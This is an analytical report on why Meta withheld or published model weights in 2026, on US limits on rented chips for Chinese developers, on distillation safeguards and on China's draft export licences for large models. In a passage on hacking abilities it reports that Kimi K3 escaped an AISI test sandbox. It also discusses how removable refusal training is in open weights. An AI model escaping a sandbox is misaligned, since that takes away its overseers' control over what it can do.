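Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics chip. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap*. The version of Muse Spark that Meta eventually published has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many. A model as small as Glimmer can learn a good deal about how the larger one approaches a task, but it can store much less knowledge.

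Glimmer did better than Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B on Meta's own tests. Raschka notes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that it came slightly behind the Qwen model on Artificial Analysis's independent index. Both rival models are about Glimmer's size, so beating them would not put it near the frontier.

By Raschka's figures, Glimmer needs 52 kibibytes of temporary memory per token while processing a text, a sixteenth of what Gemma needs. This makes it practical for a lawyer who wants to search confidential files on one computer, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to study how the most capable models work, or to a company that needs a substitute for one.

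### A delay in September and two releases in October

In September, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security", according to ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant the agent app called Muse, which Meta launched that month, or Muse Wonder, its next large model, which came out in October. Neither was an open-weight release, so the delay does not show how long safety work delays the release of weights. Zuckerberg also had an interest in reporting the delay, since an example of voluntary restraint supports his view that each company should take responsibility for its own models rather than join a coordinated slowdown.

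Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October without publishing its weights. Wang said it was competitive with the best models available (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Arab48 describes as a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. On Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, but was better at choosing and using tools.

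The weights came 66 days after the August promise. If "a few weeks" meant three or four, they were about six weeks late. Meta gave the model extra safety training because people would run it outside the company's controls, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that it passed the release criteria Meta had derived from its safety framework. This work may have caused the delay, but the delay also let Meta put Muse Wonder on sale before it gave away the older model. Outsiders don't know how long the safety training took, so they can't tell whether the delay was due to safety work, commercial timing or both.

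### Revenue and the cost of training

The commercial explanation builds on Zuckerberg's reasoning in 2024 that publishing weights cost Meta little because it did not sell access to its models. By October 2026 it did. Muse Wonder costs about $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the stronger Muse Wonder Full is available only to subscribers to Meta's programming tool, according to ABC Money's *Meta Muse Wonder models launch to challenge OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If Meta published Muse Wonder's weights, hosting companies that had not paid to train the model could sell access to it for less. Several such companies already offer Muse Spark Open.

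Meta also has to pay for its AI-related investment, which it said in July could reach $145 billion in 2026. Its revenue in the second quarter was $60.8 billion, so the investment would equal about 60 per cent of a year's revenue at that rate. Investors can reasonably ask what the company will earn from it, and ETV Bharat reports that Meta wants income beyond advertising. Fortune (2026) notes that Llama had given Meta influence while its competitors earned more by selling access.

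The timing fits less well, because Meta had barely begun to sell access in April, when it first withheld the weights of a frontier model. It may have been preparing to sell more, or wanted an assistant that competitors could not copy. Meta could also afford to publish, since it earned $15.8 billion in profit in the second quarter, mostly from advertising. Constellation Research argues that this gives Meta an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI because, unlike them, it can give models away.

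Training costs alone do not explain the change either. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that the company's new methods match the ability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. This claim is based on a series of small models and doesn't show what Muse Spark cost in total, but it does suggest that matching an older open model had become cheaper. The relevant cost is that of staying at the frontier, which Meta now hopes to recover from customers.

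### Rivals and disappointing results

Competitors could build on Llama, and some did. In January 2025, DeepSeek published models made by training two Llama models on answers from its own R1. Meta has a reason to stop publishing if its work helps competitors catch up, but imitation is probably not its main worry. It chose a permissive licence for Muse Glimmer that lets competitors adapt it freely, and Zuckerberg's August essay defends the principle that models may learn from one another. Meta may still want to keep the methods behind its best model from the competitors it is trying to overtake.

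Disappointing results are enough to explain Meta's decision not to release Behemoth, and they explain it much better than a safety rule or sales plan does. Llama 4 had received a lukewarm response, and critics accused Meta of training it on test questions, which a Meta executive denied. Releasing an expensive model that did not clearly beat cheaper ones would have added to the embarrassment.

The same explanation applies only indirectly to Muse Spark. Llama's poor reception led Meta to replace its methods and bring in new leaders, who were less attached to its old policy. Yet Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though a company that has fallen behind usually gains more from publishing its models than a leader does. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as strong on health questions and images but behind its rivals in programming and agentic work.

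### Dangerous abilities

Meta had a safety reason to withhold Muse Spark in April, though it may not have been the deciding one. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the model "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, meaning Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. An earlier version of Meta's framework already barred it from releasing a high-risk model in its current state, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*.

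Meta reduced the risk by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding safeguards to its service, including monitoring for persistent misuse. Only the filtering offers much protection once someone has the weights and is willing to retrain the model. The deployed system refused 98 per cent of requests on one test of hazardous biology, but that figure doesn't apply to a downloaded copy. Because Meta assumed that users would not have the weights, it did not run tests like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, in which an attacker retrains the model.

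That assumption limits what the report can prove about Meta's motives, because Meta had planned a closed launch and tested the model for one. The high-risk rating could have stopped a later proposal to publish the weights, but it can't have caused the July 2025 discussions about a closed model, which took place nine months before Muse Spark came out.

Meta's results also provide a reason to publish Muse Spark. Meta tested it and three unnamed open models on steps needed to acquire, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The best open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, compared with 50.0 for Muse Spark, and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an attack. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. An attacker could therefore already download much of the ability that worried Meta, so publishing would have added less risk than the rating suggests.

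Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, also reached the high-risk level before safeguards were applied, according to Meta (2026). Three months later, Meta published the weights of a version of the model's successor. Either the extra safety training made Meta more confident in protections that outsiders could try to remove, or Meta judged the added risk differently once comparable open models existed. If the second explanation is right, Meta's decisions depend on what Chinese developers publish. Results from a version that Meta had deliberately retrained for misuse would help outsiders judge the first explanation.

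### Why regulation explains little

Regulation is the weakest explanation. California's SB 53 requires the same report for open and closed models, and SB 1047, which Meta opposed, never took effect. Meta had excluded Europeans from some releases because of its disputes with the European Union, but it withheld Muse Spark's weights from everyone. The training-data rules Zuckerberg complained about in August apply to closed models too. They could make an American open model worse than a Chinese one, but they give Meta no reason to keep a finished model's weights private.

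The White House framework gave companies a small incentive to release open weights, because it exempted open-weight models from government review. Officials explained the exemption to companies six days before Meta announced Muse Glimmer. That was too little time to train the model, and Zuckerberg had promised in April to release open models.

Meta's two October releases help to separate the effect of rules from that of other motives. In the same week, under the same laws, Meta published the weights of its older model and kept those of its best model, Muse Wonder, private. Protecting revenue could explain that choice, and so could safety, since the more capable model is probably also the more dangerous one. Meta's treatment of Muse Wonder once it has a better model to sell would be stronger evidence of which motive mattered. If Meta then publishes the weights, even though the model is no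 safer, it probably kept them private for revenue. If it still keeps them private after Muse Wonder has stopped earning much, safety becomes the better explanation.

### Why counting releases is misleading

Meta published two general-purpose Llama 4 models in 2025 and two Muse models between August and October 2026. These equal counts don't show that Meta stayed as open, because they leave out how each model compared with what Meta kept for itself.

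| Model | Date | Weights published at launch | Meta's best available model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Yes | No |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | No | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Yes | No |

Until 2025, people who downloaded Meta's weights got the best model it offered anyone. In 2026 they got a small model distilled from Muse Spark, then a large one three days after Meta began selling a better model. A count of open-weight releases treats Muse Glimmer and Llama 3.1 405B as equal. The count would rise if Meta released five more small models, even if it never released the weights of another large one.

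Rankings that include only American open models can hide the same decline. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from an American company, but by Meta's own figures it scored nearly nine points below Kimi K3 on the programming benchmark, and Meta was already selling a better model.

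## American limits on chips and rented computing for Chinese developers

Most strong open-weight models, including Kimi K3, come from Chinese companies. American limits on the computing power these companies can use therefore affect which open-weight models the public gets and when, although the limits don't cover publishing weights.

### How Chinese developers kept using American chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI training, sold versions designed for the Chinese market, such as the H800, until an October 2023 update restricted those too, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, loosened its policy on direct sales somewhat in January 2026, when its *Revision to License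 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China.

A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rules restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether that included chips in a Malaysian data centre that sold computing time to Chinese customers. In May 2025, BIS also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited cloud access. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, largely to serve Chinese customers.

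The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China got about 24 per cent of its AI computing power from chips rented abroad and another 22 per cent from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Smuggling can only be estimated roughly, but if these figures are about right, Chinese developers got almost half their computing power through routes that the controls were meant to close or had left open.

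### The rule of November 2026

A new rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, blocks most rentals of computing power by Chinese developers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and a subsidiary is classified by where its parent company has its headquarters. The seller of the chips, rather than the customer, has to apply for the licence. A data centre operator that already has the chips also has to apply if it later starts providing that much computing to Chinese customers.

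Sellers must find out whom the data centre serves and who owns those customers. If the operator won't tell them, BIS presumes they knew about the Chinese customers unless they can resolve the doubt. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's computing among several sites that work together, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. The limit also covers a Singaporean company that rents the chips and trains a model on a Chinese developer's behalf, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

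The rule has two gaps. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for customers. This exemption could be hard to police, since Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run such systems and also train advanced models. The rule also doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them, so a Chinese developer could still rent any number of them in Texas under this rule.

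A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only pre-approved companies.

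Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence. On 1 December, BIS confirmed in guidance that some of them need one by 17 February 2027 to keep serving those customers, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".) BIS may grant licences case by case, but Mint reports that data centres in the region expect them to be hard to get. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, and BIS could still revise it.

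Some operators may drop Chinese customers before February. BIS now maintains that the 2023 restriction already applied wherever Chinese companies used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has told companies that broke the restriction to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as open to challenge. Even so, an operator whose data centre was built mainly for Chinese customers has a reason to drop them early, before its past business draws attention.

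The rule had effects within days. Nvidia told the manufacturers that build its chips into servers to stop shipping to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for a project to supply ByteDance. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports*, the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, on a list of companies that sellers need a licence to supply.

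How much computing Chinese developers lose over the longer term depends on enforcement. In 2025, the United States had only eight export-control officers abroad to check where chips had ended up, only one of whom covered Southeast Asia. Mint reports that there should be 20 worldwide by the end of 2026. Some in the industry expect small data centre companies with only Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China, which would keep some of this computing power within Chinese developers' reach. Governments in the region could make smuggling harder. A senior State Department official said on 1 December that Singapore's cooperation had impressed Washington, according to The Standard's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*.

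### How much training fits under the limit

A chip's total processing performance is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,832. Exceeding the limit takes 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s.

No training run reaches a chip's top speed, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of top speed, which is a reasonable assumption for a large run, 750 H100s together perform

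750 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2.97 × 10^17 operations per second.

The Chinese models with the most training compute each used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by the chips' combined speed gives about 67 million seconds, or 780 days. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer that could do all the arithmetic in that form would need about 390 days. Developers keep some steps at higher precision, so the actual time would fall between the two. The score is the same in either case, because the speed doubles when the number of bits halves.

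| Training compute, FLOP | Example | Days on 750 H100s, 16-bit | Days on 750 H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^24 | Kimi K2.5 | 226 | 113 |
| 9.7 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 378 | 189 |
| 2 × 10^25 | Largest Chinese models | 780 | 390 |
| 10^26 | Threshold of the American state laws | 3,900 | 1,950 |

A developer would need about 6,500 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3,250 in 8-bit, to finish the 2 × 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. Even the lower number is more than four times the limit. A developer that depends on foreign data centres therefore can't train a new flagship model in a competitive time without a licensed supplier. It could still do a good deal of post-training within the limit, since a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 39 days in 16-bit arithmetic.

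A developer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies. This would work for separate jobs, such as experiments or generating training text, but probably not for one large training run. The ten sites would have to exchange data constantly, which is slow over long distances and would probably make them linked data centres under the rule.

### The reported delays of GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

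On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that two of the leading open-weight developers expected delays, citing anonymous sources. Neither company responded to Reuters' questions. The Business Times published the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Two of these people said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not. One of them said that the company had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The same person said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had already contributed to the delay.

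The rule can't explain much of the missed November date. It took effect on 19 November and gave existing suppliers until February, while a model due that month should have been nearly finished. Distillation safeguards better explain the first part of the delay, though the word "partly" means there may be other causes. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's previous release, and larger models are harder to train. It would also exceed the two-trillion-parameter threshold in China's draft export rules, which could keep Z.ai from releasing the weights even after it finishes training. The American rule could contribute to the further slip into 2027, but that slip is one person's forecast.

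Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the public will have lost less from the delay of GLM-5.5 than the difference in size between the two models suggests.

Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents computing power for training and prefers foreign suppliers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects this six-month interval to grow to a year or more if it loses foreign computing completely, because suppliers in China could not fully replace it. On that person's estimate, Kimi K4 could come out around the middle of 2027, about six months later than the January release expected on a six-month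 schedule.

This estimate describes the worst case. Moonshot might keep some access through licensed suppliers or data centres below the limit. It is looking for computing power in Europe, but the rule applies there too, so a European supplier would need a licence for a cluster large enough to train a flagship model. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. It would compete for that Chinese capacity with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which are likely to lose foreign computing at the same time. According to The Information, Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

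If nobody published a better open-weight model than Kimi K3.1 Pro before the end of June 2027, its lag on Raschka's measure would grow from 93 days in early December to about 300. That is unlikely, because Moonshot can keep improving K3 with further training and several other companies could overtake it. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the effects would vary because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

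A delay at one company therefore need not delay the best open-weight model available. However, the reports of these private companies' plans come from anonymous sources. OpenAI publicly announced a release date for gpt-oss and then missed it. Z.ai and Moonshot had made no comparable promise, so any delay on their part is harder to measure.

### Distillation and the attempts to block it

Distillation, or training a model on a more capable model's answers, saves computing power because another company has already paid to train the more capable model. It also saves some of the work of writing good examples of reasoning or programming.

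Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies have a commercial interest in explaining Chinese models' success this way, but only they have the records of who used their services.

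In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and told China's *National Business Daily* that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This could be true even if some distilled text went into the training, because architecture and training examples can both improve a model. The denial came two months before Anthropic's accusation, so it doesn't address its details. *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site GSMinfo, mentions a separate analysis in which Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of American ones. If so, the practice is common in the industry, but the analysis can't establish how much any one model gained.

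The number of exchanges suggests that distillation helps mainly with post-training. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 200 million would yield 200 billion tokens. That is about half of one per cent of the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B appears to have used in training, and several companies would have shared it. It is far too little text to train a model from scratch, but a great deal for post-training, which needs far less.

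This agrees with what Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA. He expects safeguards against distillation to slow some Chinese companies' intermediate releases first, because those depend on post-training. The limits on rented computing would mainly affect the large early training runs behind new flagships. But flagships need post-training too, so blocked distillation could have delayed GLM-5.5.

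OpenAI and Anthropic built these safeguards themselves, so any delay the safeguards cause does not depend on the Commerce Department's rule. The two obstacles can make each other worse. A developer that can't get answers from Claude could make more of its own training text with its own models, but that takes computing power.

Blocking by two companies does not stop Chinese developers from using other companies' models. One of Reuters' sources said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development, but that the company had turned to models from Google and Meta. Google can try to detect this on its own service, and Meta can do the same for Muse Wonder. But Meta has published the weights of Muse Spark Open, so anyone can run that model privately and collect as many answers as their chips can produce. American open-weight models could therefore help Chinese developers recover part of what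 closed companies withhold, though Muse Spark Open's answers are less useful for training than those of the best closed models.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

Chinese developers can also replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones, but DeepSeek's experience suggests that switching can cause delays. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed R2, the successor to its R1 model, after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which the authorities had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 that May, but after repeated technical problems it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. The newspaper said the launch was also delayed because preparing the training data took longer than expected.

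American controls contributed to this delay only indirectly. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to depend less on Nvidia partly because Washington kept restricting Nvidia's chips, but the failed attempt resulted from pressure within China. A company free to train on the Nvidia chips it already had would probably have lost less time.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, eleven months after the reported date for R2, a different model. In the meantime, it published improved versions of its older V3. Z.ai did much the same on a smaller scale when it released GLM-5.4 while GLM-5.5 was late. When a shortage delays a flagship model, a developer can partly fill the gap by training an older base model further.

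DeepSeek kept working near the frontier despite the delay, but CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind in May 2026, which suggests that the delay set the company back somewhat.

Chinese chips had not replaced Nvidia's by the end of that year. CNA reports that China's leading developers still depend heavily on Nvidia for flagship models, especially in the early stages of training. Those stages need thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the whole run. Running a finished model is easier because the work can be divided among small groups of chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on such systems, so they may be better prepared for the new rule than Moonshot.

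### The argument that scarcity made Chinese models efficient

Some critics of the chip controls argue that they made Chinese developers stronger competitors by forcing them to do more with less. The best evidence is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which exchange data more slowly than H100s do. Its engineers wrote software to reduce that traffic, did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit form, and used a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 did better than Meta's model on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

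The software for the H800's slow connections was a response to the controls, since Nvidia slowed the connections to comply with them. The controls are a less convincing explanation for Chinese developers' other efficiency gains. Google researchers described mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, five years before the controls, and Mistral published one in 2023 without facing any American restrictions. Meta had all the chips it could afford and still claims to have cut the computing needed to match Llama 4 Maverick by more than 90%. The controls probably made Chinese companies try harder, but training is so expensive that every developer has good reason to make it efficient.

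Distillation also explains some of the apparent efficiency. If a model learns from Claude's or GPT's answers, its developer's computing bill leaves out the far larger sum that Anthropic or OpenAI spent on the original. According to Reuters, the new safeguards and the new rule both threaten Chinese developers' advantage of offering competitive models at low cost.

Efficient methods make each chip more useful, which raises the value of having more of them. When DeepSeek publishes a better method, American companies can use it on larger clusters. Moonshot, which relied heavily on foreign Nvidia chips, had the shortest release lag of any Chinese developer in Raschka's comparison. This is evidence against the idea that a chip shortage helps developers overall, though it is weak because the companies differ in many other ways.

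Defenders of the argument can reply that Chinese models stayed close to the frontier for four years under the controls. Epoch AI found an average lag of about four months in early 2026. This is good evidence that the controls, as the United States enforced them, did not push open-weight models far behind. But renting and smuggling supplied nearly half of China's AI computing power in 2026, so this record is little help in predicting what would happen if both routes closed.

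Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but he expects Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later as they adapt to domestic chips. He considers the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips the real benchmark from now on. A flagship model trained this way would make American limits on rented computing much less important for the timing of open releases. Until Chinese companies can train one reliably, Moonshot's next releases should be the most sensitive to the rule, and the February deadline comes before its source expects Kimi K4.

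## China's draft export licences for large models

American limits on computing affect which models Chinese developers can train, and China's government has proposed controlling the export of finished models. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft rule that would require an export licence for the core technology of the country's largest models, including their weights. Publishing the weights online would count as an export, but the Ministry of Commerce promises to approve such releases almost immediately.

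### A draft list and a duty to register

Part of Announcement 48 is a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Companies can't export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six prohibited and 17 restricted technologies among the AI entries. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* traces the catalogue back to 2001, with revisions in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. The government added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

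The other part has been in force since 16 October. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must register the export on the Ministry of Commerce's online platform. This applies if the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, comes under foreign ownership or control, or does anything else the ministry later specifies. Companies must also register exports already under way on that date. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

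Registration, which is not a licence, is meant to give officials information about exports and help them guard against risks, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. They add that a company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision that came with a registration requirement, and thinks the government is collecting data before it decides what to license.

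The registration rules do not mention open-weight releases by name, but a developer that publishes weights under an open licence gives people abroad permission to use them, which fits the rule on licensing. ChinaTalk adds that the registration form has a field for exports made without a contract, and suggests this may refer to open releases.

### Three tests for a large model

The draft's entry on large models covers more than weights. It includes important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making a model train or run faster. Exporting any of these would require a licence if the model meets at least one of three tests:

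- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities at the time of export.

The compute test uses the same threshold as several American rules, 10^26 FLOP, and did not cover any released Chinese model as of 20 October. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach that threshold only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B appears to have used.

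The size test counts all of a model's parameters, not just the active ones, so it already covers some Chinese models and could soon cover most of the country's flagships. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, found four above the threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai had models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to pass two trillion. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

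The ranking test is the broadest and the hardest to predict. A model could qualify through its ranking on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure. The rankings can come from major testing organisations or large platforms in China or abroad, but the draft does not name any. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree, and that a top-ten place on one narrow measure could be enough. Kimi K3 would have met the test in July, when it topped a major coding leaderboard. The usage measure could also cover cheap, popular models that are far less capable than frontier models.

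| Model | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least two trillion parameters | Global top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes | Yes, for coding in July 2026 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | No | Yes | Depends on the ranking |
| ERNIE 5.0 | No | Yes | Depends on the ranking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | No, 1.6 trillion | Depends on the ranking |
| GLM-5.3 | No | No | Depends on the ranking |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | No | No | Depends on the ranking |
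| GLM-5.5, not yet released | Unknown | Yes, roughly 3 trillion | Not yet ranked |

GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro both score slightly higher than Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's general index, so the size test misses two models that are at least as capable. The ranking test could cover both models, but their developers could not have known this at the design stage, because a model's rank depends on what competitors have released by the day of export.

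The ranking test also gives developers a reason to delay publishing weights. If a model below the other two thresholds drops out of the top ten, it no longer needs a licence as a large model. A company could sell access to its best model for some months and publish the weights once newer models have overtaken it, much as Meta did with Muse Spark. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

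### Training data and hacking ability

A model that meets none of these criteria could still be covered because of its training data. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data". Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that core data is information whose leak could pose a particularly serious threat to political security, the economy or public order. Important data, a lower category, is information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that these controls can apply to a model even if the data never leaves China.

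A developer is exempt from the licence requirement for important data if the data is lawfully available to the public. It is also exempt if the data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material and three other conditions are met: the data has not substantially improved the model's ability to help develop core technologies in that field, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measure the share in tokens, a developer using 36 trillion tokens could include up to 36 billion tokens of important data. A model that meets these conditions is still subject to the tests of compute, size and ranking.

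According to The Straits Times, the size test applies to models trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal instead treats size and training on important data as separate grounds for control, as does Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). On the law firms' reading, Kimi K3 needs a licence because of its size, whatever data Moonshot trained it on.

The draft's rules on hacking are stricter than those on size. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, military systems or core government systems. Colville lists escaping from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and self-replication among the abilities covered. AI that helps find software flaws and meets the draft's benchmarks would need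 a licence but would not be banned from export.

These entries seem to be written for specialised tools, and it is unclear how they apply to a general model that can write malicious code among many other things. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider a technology's actual functions and intended use as well as its measured performance. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by AISI, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Because of that escape, a lawyer at Moonshot would have to take seriously the possibility that Kimi K3 meets the thresholds for the ban, although the escape doesn't prove that it does.

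The proposed automatic licence for open-source releases applies only to restricted technology, not to prohibited technology. If officials classed a model as prohibited because of its hacking capabilities, its developer could not publish the weights, even if the model was small.

### What counts as an export

The ministry explains in questions and answers published with the announcement that an export takes place when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Foreigners who use a model through a website receive only its answers, so the model has not moved. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes this as separating an underlying capability, such as model weights, from the products and services built on it.

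| How people abroad get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not controlled |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | Not controlled |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export, needing a licence |
| As newly published open weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
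| As weights that are already public | Not controlled |

The ministry's answer about online services mentions only restricted models, so a developer whose model fell under the ban on hacking technology or core data could not safely assume it was still allowed to sell access abroad.

As under American law, the exclusion for public technology raises the question of whether it covers the first upload or only later copies. The Chinese draft fairly clearly exempts only later copies, because an automatic licence for open-source releases would be pointless if the first upload were already exempt. A developer would therefore have to apply before publishing, after which anyone could copy the weights without a licence.

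The draft could therefore delay some hosting services without delaying the release of the weights. Some foreign cloud services offer Chinese models, as Amazon's does with Z.ai's. If a Chinese developer wanted to give a foreign cloud company a private copy of a restricted model to prepare for launch day, it would need a licence and might not qualify for the automatic one. If the developer published the weights first, the cloud company could download them.

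Training abroad could also require a licence, since the developer would have to send its source code and architecture design to the foreign data centre. The ministry offers automatic licences for data centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, and for joint research that uses foreign resources, but it does not mention rented data centres.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the exclusion for lightweight versions is also vague. A small model distilled for a phone probably qualifies, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight", and a company can't assume its product is excluded just because it calls it an on-device model. The vagueness matters less to developers that publish their weights, because they can use the automatic licence instead.

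### Whether the licence would be automatic in practice

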